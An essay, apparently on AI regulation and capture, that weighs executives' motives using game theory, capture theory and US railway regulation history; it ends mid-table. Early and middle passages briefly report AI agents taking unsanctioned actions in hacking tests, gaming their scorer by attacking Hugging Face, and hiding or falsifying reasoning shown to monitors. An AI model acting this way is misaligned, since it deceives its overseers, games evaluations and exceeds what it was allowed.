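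Amodei says that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though milder, have happened at other companies, including his own. He therefore rejects the argument a sceptic could make that OpenAI told its agents to hack things and failed to contain them, so the remedy is better containment at OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with no models to sell, provides some support for his view. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into a public software project. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Because these were also hacking tests, the evidence is much stronger for agents that someone has set to hack than for agents doing ordinary office work.

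### Why a company that wants to slow down asks for a law

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the companies they are the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it". Sacks saw no need for an antitrust waiver or a government approval process. A small example from game theory shows why a company might want to slow down but still not do it.

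Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is how highly A's leaders rate the outcome, counting both profit and danger, and the second is how highly B's leaders rate it.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies like a joint slowdown best. The worst result for either is to slow down alone, since it loses its customers and the danger remains. A would slow if it were sure that B would slow, because 4 is better than 3, and would race if it were sure that B would race, because 2 is better than 0.

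Usually A can't be sure that B will slow. Let *p* be the probability that it does. Slowing is then worth 4*p* to A on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing is better only when *p* is above two thirds, so a company that wants everyone to slow down will still race if it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival will race. Extra rivals make slowing harder to justify. If A has three rivals, each with an independent 85 per cent chance of slowing, there is only a 61 per cent chance that all three do.

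Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, but the table shows what game theorists call an assurance game. It would be a prisoner's dilemma if the 3s were 5s, because each company would then do best by racing while the other held back. In an assurance game, good evidence that the other company has slowed is enough to make a company slow too, and embedded evaluators might supply it. A prisoner's dilemma requires a penalty, because a company would race even if it trusted its rival to slow. A fine worth 3 points for racing would make slowing the better choice in either game, whatever the rival did.

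A company in A's position is already free to slow down. It asks for a law because a law would bind B too. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Amodei making this point: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) also warns that antitrust law might forbid the voluntary agreement that Sacks recommends.

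Sacks would rely on product liability instead, so that a careless company pays for the harm it causes. This works well for harms that a company can afford. But a firm that could cause more damage than it can pay for has too little reason to be careful, as the legal economist Steven Shavell explained in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986). The largest AI companies might be able to pay for the damage from Amodei's botnet, but none could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

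The table is a weaker answer to Sacks if one company is far ahead. If A led by a year, it could spend three months on safety and still be ahead, so slowing alone might be worth 3 to A instead of 0. Slowing would then be A's better choice whatever B did. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, but that gives neither much of a lead over the other. Sacks is right about short delays, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes one. A lead of a few months would not cover the year or two that Amodei wants.

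The table also assumes the danger that it is supposed to explain. The example shows that a frightened company would have good reason to ask for a law, but we can't infer from such a request that the company is frightened. Executives who saw no danger might still like a joint slowdown best, if it let them spend less without losing customers.

### Warnings from scientists and staff

Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, would gain nothing if start-ups had to pay for expensive audits. Both have warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI. So has Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. In 2024 the three and more than twenty other researchers published "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" in *Science*. The article urged governments to be ready to license the development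 of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if necessary, two years before Amodei asked for something close to licensing.

Such fears are fairly common in the field. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI". Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, and even experts can only guess at the risk of extinction.

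Other independent scientists disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will change society slowly, as electricity did, and that people will keep control of it. They wrote before the incidents of 2026, which weaken their argument somewhat. The academic warnings show that the companies did not make up the danger to promote regulation, but they don't settle how large the danger is.

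Employees know more about the newest models than professors do, but most of them hold shares in their companies. Jacob Coxon is a partial exception. He resigned from Anthropic in September after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. In his resignation post, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he wrote that AI's builders sincerely fear it could wipe out humanity before the decade is out, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He still has a financial interest, because he owns shares in OpenAI, where he worked before. But PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he thought neither company was acting responsibly. He is more believable because his criticism was restrained. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety so far, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut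 corners later.

A researcher at each company had left before him, in February, and the one from OpenAI cited ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). In November Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models, and some wanted training to stop. One worry was that the newest models hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and staff feared the executives would put profit first.

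These sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say how many employees disagree with them. Still, their complaint is hard to explain as a sales campaign, since they said their employers' best products might never be fit to sell. The July petition, "Pacing the Frontier", is weaker evidence of independent opinion among staff because, according to Altman, OpenAI helped shape the wording.

### Sincere belief and self-interest

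Many critics accept that Amodei means what he says. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker called him surely sincere and added that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), the journalist Reed Albergotti also judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking". That is only one reporter's impression, but he had no company to protect. The more serious objection is that people find it easy to believe what is in their financial interest.

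Amodei and Altman both warned about AI before either had an AI company to defend. Amodei traces his work on AI risk to 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. That year he and five co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper describes reward hacking, in which a system earns its score without doing the job, and gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so switches off its own vision. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about their scorer did something quite similar. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he went on to call for governments to regulate it.

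Even a long-held belief can change when a fortune is at stake, and Amodei's strategy for Anthropic makes such a change hard to detect. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful company that behaves responsibly pushes others to copy it, and he says it works best when Anthropic is in the lead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. On this theory, almost anything that helps Anthropic commercially can also count as good for safety. Karpf, who believes that Amodei has a conscience, observes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei could reply that Anthropic needs money to stay ahead and must stay ahead to influence the others, but the same argument could be used to justify nearly any business decision.

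Self-interest may therefore affect which rules he proposes more than whether he is afraid. Several rules might reduce the same danger, and a sincere executive can still favour the one that suits the company. Karpf notes that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Even if the tests made everyone safer, rivals would have to start paying for that work while Anthropic's costs hardly changed.

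## The case for judging the rules and not the motives

A third group of writers wants the government to regulate AI but does not want the AI companies to write the rules. These writers would rather examine a proposed rule than the motives behind it, because an executive acting out of greed or fear can propose either a good rule or a bad one.

Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump "a fool to say no regulation's needed" and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A company's unfitness to write a law is not a reason to go without one, though opponents of regulation often use it that way. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, adds that chief executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of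 AI Dread?*, complains that Altman and Amodei talk like passive witnesses to a danger that somebody else should prevent.

Karpf makes the most detailed argument of this kind. However sincere Amodei may be, Karpf expects Anthropic to revise any proposal that gets in its way. His main example is the embedded evaluators. Bank examiners have some power over a bank because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators at Anthropic would work beside people with the same skills and far higher pay. Karpf has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and predicts that an evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. If Anthropic's own funders paid the evaluators more, the evaluators would depend on those funders. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy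 company collapsed in 2001.

Karpf is wrong to say that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Amodei wants the law to make evaluators compulsory and to let an agency stop a training run. But the problem of pay would remain under such a law. Congress would also have to pay evaluators well enough to stay independent, or limit how soon they could take a job with the company they evaluate.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) would go further than Amodei. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, they want a new federal agency that would enforce safety testing, promote competition and protect personal data. They distrust the idea of a FINRA for AI, which Hassabis proposed in the summer and Altman and Musk praised. While Sacks fears that such a body would grow too strong, Ramzanali and Lenhart think it would be too weak, because the real FINRA enforces laws that Congress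 passed and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Critics of AI companies sometimes propose the same rules as the companies. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) blame the summer's cyberattacks on badly designed experiments by AI companies. They conclude that the law should cover development and testing as well as release. Eight weeks later, in November, Amodei asked for much the same. It would be odd to think the idea became unsound because he had taken it up.

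### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained how people with opposite motives come to support the same rule. In 1976 he joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations, and found that some companies were afraid he would get costly rules abolished. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) he compared these companies to sellers of illegal liquor. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported them because the closures removed their legal competition for a day.

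In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle explained that the Baptists provide a public moral reason, which a politician can repeat to voters. The bootleggers are less visible and spend some of their expected profits on getting the law passed. Yandle thought that neither moral appeals nor campaign money could get the law passed alone. Once it has passed, the Baptists watch for violations, which protects the bootleggers' market for free. The two groups need not cooperate or even speak to each other.

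The side that profits from a rule tends to shape its details, because its profit depends on them. Bootleggers wanted a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but would have opposed a ban on drinking it, while Baptists could have accepted either. Yandle's best example is a 1977 change to the Clean Air Act, which made every new coal-fired power plant install scrubbers, costly equipment that removes sulphur from smoke. The rule applied even to plants that burned low-sulphur coal, so it removed much of the reason to buy such coal from the western states. Producers of dirtier eastern coal and most environmental groups celebrated. A limit on the sulphur leaving the chimney would have let each plant choose the cheapest way to comply. Yandle therefore looks for clauses that prescribe a technology instead of a result, or that treat new plants more harshly than old ones.

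Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, used the theory against AI safety advocates in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023). His Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI endangered humanity, and his bootleggers were executives who would profit if regulation protected a few approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source software. He suspected that some apparent Baptists were bootleggers too, because universities and activist groups paid them to criticise AI. His precedent was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were too big to fail, but the biggest banks grew bigger. Andreessen allowed that the Baptists might be right about the danger, but argued that the bootleggers usually win anyway.

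Anthropic fits neither group neatly, because it issues the moral warning and might also profit from the law. Yandle saw something similar in the climate politics of the 1990s, when American corn growers defended their ethanol subsidy as a way to fight global warming. He described such groups as bootleggers in Baptist costume.

The theory explains how a law gets passed but doesn't show whether the law is good. In the late 1980s the chemical company DuPont began supporting international limits on CFCs, the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. It was well placed to sell the substitutes, so it was a bootlegger by Yandle's definition. The limits worked, and the ozone layer is recovering. Hovenkamp (2017), in *Appraising the Progressive State*, gives the simpler example of health insurers, who very likely profit from restrictions on smoking, though that does not make the restrictions bad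 for the public. Andreessen's argument also applies to investors like himself, who have sincere allies in people who care about economic freedom.

### Carpenter and Moss's test for capture

A theory that fits good and bad laws equally well can't identify capture, so we need another test. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. It compares the usual reasoning to convicting a son of his father's murder because neighbours heard the two quarrel. The quarrel would justify an investigation, but a conviction would still require evidence that he did it.

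Their definition is stricter than the usual one. The shift towards the industry's interest must be consistent or repeated, and it must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

1. State what the public interest is, in terms specific enough that someone could show the statement to be wrong.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
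3. Show that the industry intended the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Hardly any case passes. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which The Alpena News presents as plain capture, probably comes closest, but even there they find proof of the third step elusive. The evidence is weaker for another supposed classic, the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Later writers attributed the refusal to the influence of existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. *Conclusion*, Moss and Carpenter's closing chapter in the book, reports that David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found essentially no evidence of this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision as the stations.

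Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between strong and weak capture. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new law and agency. It is weak when the industry's influence makes regulation worse but the public still gains from having it. Suppose a rule brings benefits worth 100 and costs 60 to carry out, for a net value of 40. If industry influence wastes 25 of that, the public still gains 15 and the capture is weak. If it wastes 50, the public loses 10 and the capture is strong. They suspect that strong capture is rare. A rule can even give the industry everything it wants and still be only weakly captured, because the distinction depends on what the public gets. On this view, a bad motive is a reason to look for ways to improve a proposal, but not enough reason to reject it.

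Industries can also capture regulation by weakening it, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They think it has been more common in recent decades than the use of regulation to keep out rivals. One method is for federal officials to override stricter state rules, as they did with state mortgage laws before the 2008 crisis.

### How far the AI case meets the test

Critics of the AI companies can take the first step today by saying that a law serves the public if it prevents more harm than it causes through delay and lost competition. Suppose a licensing law costs $50 billion a year and guards against a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The law is worth having if it reduces the chance of that catastrophe by more than 1 in 2,000 each year. Amodei presumably thinks a good law would reduce it by much more than that, and Sacks by much less. Nobody can measure the reduction,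 so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will disagree at this first step too.

The second step cannot be applied to federal law, because Congress has not passed anything that could have shifted, but states have passed relevant laws. Besides those in California and New York, Ramzanali and Lenhart report one in Illinois that will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. A researcher could compare the first drafts of these laws with the final texts and ask who gained from each change. The history of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, suggests corrosive capture. It would have imposed safety requirements on the largest developers, but large parts of the technology industry fought it, as the AI Now Institute recounts, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Calling that capture would still require showing that the bill would have served the public.

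For the third step, the companies' actions are easy to document because Amodei publishes his requests, but their intent is not. The companies also want different things. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, although Meta is as much an incumbent as Google. Even if Congress passed Amodei's whole outline, the hacking incidents and public alarm might explain the vote better than Anthropic's lobbying.

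Sacks later argued that the result would be regulatory capture even if Amodei acted from ideology. Carpenter and Moss's definition also rules this out, because it requires that the companies knowingly pushed the law away from the public interest. This is a weakness of their definition as much as of his argument, since a sincere mistake could still leave customers with fewer companies to choose from and higher prices. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real cases. It also suits historians better than legislators, who have to vote before anyone knows what a law will do.

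### Hovenkamp and the economic record

Hovenkamp, a legal scholar, doubts the larger theory behind the charge of regulatory capture. If regulation mostly serves special interests and special interests slow growth, countries that regulate heavily should grow slowly. He finds that the United States grew faster after it began to regulate. Real output per person grew by roughly 1.4 to 1.5 per cent a year in the nineteenth century, but by 2.75 per cent a year from 1940 to 1980 and 2.28 per cent from 1980 to 2000. Over forty years, the nineteenth-century rate would raise income by roughly three quarters, while the 1940 to 1980 rate would nearly triple it.

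These figures can't show that regulation caused the growth. Education and technology changed enormously over the same period, and Hovenkamp notes that economists had to reconstruct the nineteenth-century numbers later. He claims only that the record shifts the burden of proof to those who say that regulation harms the economy. That is reasonable, but it tells us little about any single law. The economy grew despite a federal law against a substitute for whipping cream, which Hovenkamp himself describes as a thorough product of capture by the dairy industry.

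Hovenkamp's explanation for the mismatch is more useful for AI. He thinks capture theorists treated the unregulated market as the public interest, so almost any departure from it looked like capture. But if markets often fail, doing nothing can also serve a special interest. Blocking a bill in Congress is also much easier than passing one, because a majority in either chamber can stop it. His examples are the long resistance to rules on tobacco, guns and fossil fuels.

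### When motive is evidence

Those who suspect the companies can fairly reply that judging a rule by its effects assumes someone outside the industry can work out what those effects are. A legislator may be unable to tell whether a technical definition covers the most dangerous models or just a rival's. In that case, who drafted the definition and what they stood to gain are useful evidence of what it may conceal. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a modest version of this point when it calls for "a modicum of skepticism" towards someone with so much money at stake. Yandle's theory also supports it, since the bootleggers' advantage usually lies in the details of a rule.

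Checking a rule can remove most of the suspicion that it hides an advantage, but the drafter's motive still matters afterwards. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of the technical clauses drafted by an interested company hide an advantage for it, compared with one in ten of those by a disinterested drafter. An outside expert spots a hidden advantage four times in five and never raises a false alarm. If the expert finds nothing, the chance that the clause hides an advantage falls from 50 per cent to about 17 for the company, and from 10 per cent to about 2 for the disinterested drafter.

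The reply is stronger if the experts are not independent. The New Republic argued in June that Altman and Amodei present themselves as the only people who understand their products, and so the only people who know how to regulate them. Many outside evaluators know the companies' staff and may hope to work for the companies themselves. Moss and Carpenter suggest that agencies consult a wide range of independent experts and appoint officials to argue against the prevailing view. They also cite work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who found that regulators of a complex industry may have to rely on it for information. The resulting rules can favour the industry and still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

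Altman has called the capture charge "transparently, intellectually dishonest", according to Reason, but he has also said that people should not trust one company with a technology this powerful. The more easily outsiders can see what a proposal would do, the less they have to trust whoever proposed it. Any legislator can see that a 60-day wait after training a new model would bind Anthropic, although much would depend on how the law defined a significantly more capable model. Few people outside the laboratories could say whose models a limit on perplexity would stop first, so it matters much more who chose that limit.

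## Did the railways obtain their own regulation? The record from 1877 to 1920

Historians have read the private letters of the men who ran America's railways, a kind of evidence not yet available for AI executives. They also have the railway executives' testimony to Congress, the votes on each bill, and railway share prices from the months when a bill was in the news. Railway leaders often asked for federal regulation, and in 1903 and 1920 Congress gave them much of what they wanted. But in 1887 it outlawed what they wanted most, and from 1906 it gave a federal agency powers that hurt them.

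### Why railways fought rate wars

A railway must pay for land, track and locomotives before it moves a ton of freight, and these costs hardly rise with traffic. The fixed cost per ton therefore falls as traffic grows, according to Regulation's *Using Competition as a Guide* (1987), and one railway can often serve a route more cheaply than two. Where two railways served the same route anyway, both badly needed to fill their trains.

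Suppose a railway has fixed costs of $1 million a year and carries 100,000 tons, and each ton adds $2 for fuel and handling. It must charge $12 a ton to break even. If a rival offers the railway's customers $8, the railway should match it, because $8 still leaves $6 a ton towards the fixed costs, while losing the freight would leave nothing. The rival has the same reason to match any cut, so the rate may fall almost to $2, far below what either line needs to survive.

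In most trades, some firms would close at that point and the price would recover. But a railway embankment has no other use, and a bankrupt railway usually kept running. A court appointed a receiver, who suspended interest payments, and the railway could then undercut neighbours that were still paying interest. Many railways were heavily in debt. In *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself* (Thompson, 2025), the historian Richard White says the western railways might get only $75 or $80 for a $100 bond, so they owed interest on money they had never received.

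Rate wars broke out only where lines competed. Several railways ran between Chicago and New York, but a town halfway along might have just one, and that railway could charge the town more than it charged Chicago for a much longer journey. White calls the railways of the period both extremely competitive and monopolistic, which helps explain why both sides of the historical argument have so much evidence. In *Big Business and the Rise of American Statism*, Childs quotes Kolko's finding that freight rates as a whole fell almost continuously from 1877 to 1916. That is good evidence of competition, although prices in general were also falling until the late 1890s. Even while rates fell overall, a farmer served by only one railway could still be charged more than the merchants of Chicago.

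### How pools worked and why they broke down

The railways' own remedy was the pool. Its members fixed a rate and shared out the traffic or the revenue, so none of them should have had a reason to chase extra freight. The engineer Albert Fink organised the two best-known pools. Kolko thought one of them, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, was the only successful pool of its decade. The other, the Joint Executive Committee, managed freight going east from Chicago, most of it grain.

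*Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) describes the Committee as a legal cartel that set official rates and allotted each railway a share of the market. It was legal only in that nobody could be punished for joining. Courts would not enforce a pooling contract, so a member that broke the agreement owed the others nothing.

A railway could profit by secretly breaking the pool agreement. At a pool rate of $10 and an added cost of $2, a railway that gave a new customer a secret $1 rebate earned $7 on each extra ton, while its old customers went on paying the full rate. The other members would see their own traffic fall, but they could not be sure whether a rival had cheated or, for example, the harvest had been poor. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 how a cartel can survive this uncertainty. Whenever its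 members have a bad enough week, they all cut prices for a while and then return to the agreement. These price wars hurt honest members too, but without them everyone would cheat.

Porter had tested the idea on the Joint Executive Committee in "A Study of Cartel Stability" (1983). He had the official rate and the tonnage for 328 weeks, and he used a standard pricing rule:

*P* × (1 + *θ*/*η*) = *MC*

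Here *P* is the rate and *MC* is the cost of carrying one more unit. The elasticity *η* measures how much traffic a higher rate drives away, so at −2, raising the rate by 1 per cent loses 2 per cent of the traffic. *θ* measures the railways' conduct. If they compete fiercely, *θ* is 0 and the rate equals the added cost. If they act as a single monopolist, *θ* is 1, and with an elasticity of −2 the rate is twice the added cost. Porter allowed the railways' conduct to switch between a more and a less competitive state, and estimated which weeks belonged to each. A model with no switching fitted the data much worse. In the less competitive weeks, the rate was about two thirds higher and the tonnage about a third lower.

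Mariuzzo and Walsh set his estimates beside reports from the trade press of the time:

| Year | Weeks in the data | Weeks in which the pool held, by press reports | Weeks in which it held, by Porter's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 1881 | 52 | 15 | 26 |
| 1882 | 52 | 48 | 41 |
| 1883 | 52 | 47 | 52 |
| 1884 | 52 | 22 | 33 |
| 1885 | 52 | 12 | 26 |
| 1886 | 16 | 7 | 16 |

Kolko argued that private restraint failed. By this record, it failed about a quarter to two fifths of the time. The pool held well in three of its first four years and then deteriorated.

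Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, found some support for Green and Porter's theory of what set off the price wars. Mariuzzo and Walsh, using grain prices, traced the price wars to unexpected shocks in the New York market. The railways also competed with a water route that no pool could include. Ships on the Great Lakes and barges on the Erie Canal took three weeks to reach New York, compared with three days by rail, but they charged about 15 cents per 100 pounds when the railways' average was about 25. Ice closed the water route from November to late April.

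New railways also strained the pool. The Chicago and Atlantic began to compete for the same freight in 1883, and press reports indicate that the pool held in fewer than half the weeks of 1884 and 1885. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* finds that entry by new firms was a significant factor in the cartel's decisions to lower its official rate. Debt may have weakened the pool too. *The JEC Revisited* reports that the express companies, which carried parcels in the same years, were creditors and had their own cartel, which never broke down.

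A pool could not enforce its contracts in court or stop anyone from building another line. Railway leaders asked Congress for the first of these powers.

### Farmers, merchants and the railway leaders' letters

Historians before Kolko mostly credited the railways' customers with regulation. Solon Buck's *The Granger Movement* (1913) described how Midwestern farmers' clubs, called Granges, pressed state legislatures to limit railway rates in the 1870s. Lee Benson's *Merchants, Farmers, and Railroads* (1955) mainly credited New York merchants, who resented the low rates that railways gave to rival ports. In 1957 Gerald Nash pointed to Pennsylvania's small oil producers, who in 1876 backed one of the first federal bills against rebates, the secret refunds that railways were giving to John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil. *AI Needs a Grange* (Lehrer and de Quesada Covey, 2026) still draws on the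 farmers' version, offering the movement as a model for communities that want a say over AI.

In *Railroads and Regulation*, Kolko called the railways "the most important single advocates of federal regulation" between 1877 and 1916. He did not claim they had started the movement, and he accepted that no bill could have passed without support from shippers, the people who sent freight. But he thought shippers were too divided to decide what the laws contained, and that the railways could always find enough shippers to support the railways' preferred version.

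Kolko's evidence came from executives' letters, their testimony and the railway press. John Wright of the Pennsylvania Railroad was already calling for federal regulation in 1877, when other managers wanted a government-approved confederation of railways. Fink and Charles Francis Adams, who became president of the Union Pacific, told Congress that it should legalise pools and let courts enforce them. Executives also complained about hostile and conflicting state laws. From the end of the period, Kolko quotes Fairfax Harrison of the Southern Railway, who announced that the day of laissez-faire was over and added, "Personally, I do not repine at the change". In the same passage, which neilseconomics (2019) reprints, Kolko writes that railway men compared federal control with "cutthroat competition" and the state commissions, and found the federal government a blessing.

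Rothbard retold this evidence for libertarians in the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era* and added a count of railway presidents. Of 53 who served in the 1870s, 28 held political jobs before or during their presidencies, and 14 took them afterwards. These men plainly had access to politicians, but the count is not evidence of what they asked for.

The letters are real, but they come from different men at different times, so we should be careful about treating them as evidence of a single position. A manager who wanted Congress to enforce pools in 1880 was not asking for an agency that could cut his rates. Harrison spoke after Congress had created such an agency and strengthened it twice. Railway leaders praised regulation more warmly as it became harsher, probably because open resistance had stopped working. Those who accepted the law after twenty years may have opposed it at the start.

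A letter of 1892 shows how mixed the railways' motives could be. Charles Perkins, who ran the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy, wanted to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress had created five years earlier to regulate railways. Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who was about to become US attorney general, advised him against it. Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though its supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would increasingly take the railways' view as it aged. He advised Perkins "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Critics of regulation have quoted the letter ever since, with good reason. But Olney was explaining how railways could benefit from a weak agency that already existed, and the railway president he was advising wanted it gone.

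Edward Purcell examined a wider group in "Ideas and Interests" (1967), a study of what businessmen said about the Interstate Commerce Act. He found that their views were divided. Merchants, manufacturers, oil producers and railway managers each asked for whatever would protect them from a national market that had begun to threaten their trade. Most railway men opposed strong regulation, though some accepted a mild form when they thought it was unavoidable. Purcell credits the law of 1887 to a combination of groups, made up mostly of the railways' customers, rather than to the farmers or the railways.

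### The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887

The House and Senate began with different bills. In the House, John Reagan of Texas led the fight for a bill that banned pools, banned charging more for a short journey than for a longer one on the same line, and left enforcement to the courts. Senator Shelby Cullom of Illinois proposed a commission with more discretion, which the railways much preferred. In October 1886 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Wabash* case that states could not regulate rates on journeys that crossed their borders. A compromise between the two bills became law the following February.

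According to *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987), the Act required railways to charge reasonable, non-discriminatory rates, publish them and keep to them. Section 4 forbade charging more for a shorter haul than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction, and section 5 prohibited pools. The Act also kept Cullom's proposed commission, which became the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC).

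The railways had asked Congress to enforce pools, and Congress banned them. This is the most obvious problem for Kolko's thesis, as he knew. He could answer that the rest of the Act was mild, that published rates made secret rate cuts harder, and that the railways soon formed associations that did much of what pools had done. All of this is true, but it describes how the railways made the best of the law after it passed.

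The House votes support the same conclusion. Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, studied the House's recorded votes on railway regulation from 1878 to 1887. The House chose Reagan's bill over Cullom's by 134 votes to 104. Members from the former Confederate states favoured Reagan's bill by 57 to 4. Without southern votes, Reagan's side would have lost every contested vote before the final one. On final passage, New England's members split evenly and nearly all other members voted yes.

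They wanted to know whether congressmen had voted according to their districts' interest in railways or according to a more general outlook. They used each man's votes on all subjects, about 900 in a typical career, to estimate his position on a two-dimensional map. One dimension ran from the South to the North-East, and roughly from hostility towards large corporations to sympathy with them. The other separated farming from urban districts in the North. A line across the map then divided the expected yes votes from the expected no votes. On the three closest votes in the final Congress, this method classified 91 to 94 per cent of members correctly. Using the economic traits of their districts instead, such as the amount of railway capital and the value of farmland, classified 73 to 81 per cent correctly.

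Poole and Rosenthal estimated members' positions again from 161 earlier votes, all but four of them on other subjects, in case the railway votes had influenced the first estimates. A single dimension still correctly classified 87 per cent of members on the choice between the Reagan and Cullom bills.

Members of Congress from places with more railway capital and higher railway profits were less likely to vote for the final compromise, the opposite of what we would expect if the railways had obtained the Act. Southerners had their own reasons to vote for it, since northern investors had taken over many southern lines after the Civil War and lower rates would move money from North to South. Poole and Rosenthal point out that Kolko suggested southern merchants opposed regulation, and that he did not comment on the region's broad support for it.

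Votes are limited evidence because lobbyists do much of their work before a bill reaches the floor. Poole and Rosenthal accept that members must have bargained hard over the economic details beforehand. Gilligan and his two co-authors studied that bargaining separately in *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice*. They argued that an interest wins when it has supporters on the right committee, whose members can veto proposals, and that a bill needing both chambers' approval must satisfy the interests strong in each. Short-haul shippers were strong in the House and railways in the Senate. On this account, the railways shaped the Act by blocking parts of Reagan's plan, but that does not mean they obtained the Act.

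### What investors expected from the Act

The best statistical evidence for Kolko's thesis comes from an event study, which tests whom investors expected a law to help by comparing share prices with the rest of the market when news about the law arrived. Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, found that the Act had a significant positive effect on railway shares, and that they fell in the 1890s when courts severely restricted the ICC's powers. Prager concluded that Kolko's side was right and that railways had welcomed regulation because it helped them to enforce cartel-like agreements.

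Gilligan and colleagues also found gains, but explained them differently. They followed monthly returns from 1884 to 1888 on five groups of railways and one group of coal companies, which sent freight over short distances. They estimated how each group's returns normally moved with the stock market, prices, iron output and bank clearings. They then measured the returns these factors did not explain in the two months around the *Wabash* ruling and in April and May 1887, when the ICC began to interpret the short-haul rule.

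Over both periods combined, the coal companies gained 15.8 per cent, the southern railways 13.1 per cent and the railways of the Joint Executive Committee 11 per cent. The other three groups gained between 2 and 5 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. If short-haul shippers and railways both gained, the likely losers were long-haul shippers, who had benefited from the rate wars.

An example with invented numbers shows how a ban on overcharging small towns could raise a railway's profits. A railway carries 100 tons of long-haul freight and 300 tons of short-haul freight. It charges $25 a ton for both and spends $5 a ton to carry them. It could take 20 tons from its rivals by cutting its long-haul rate to $24.

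| | No short-haul rule | With the short-haul rule |
|---|---|---|
| Long-haul profit before the cut | 100 × $20 = $2,000 | $2,000 |
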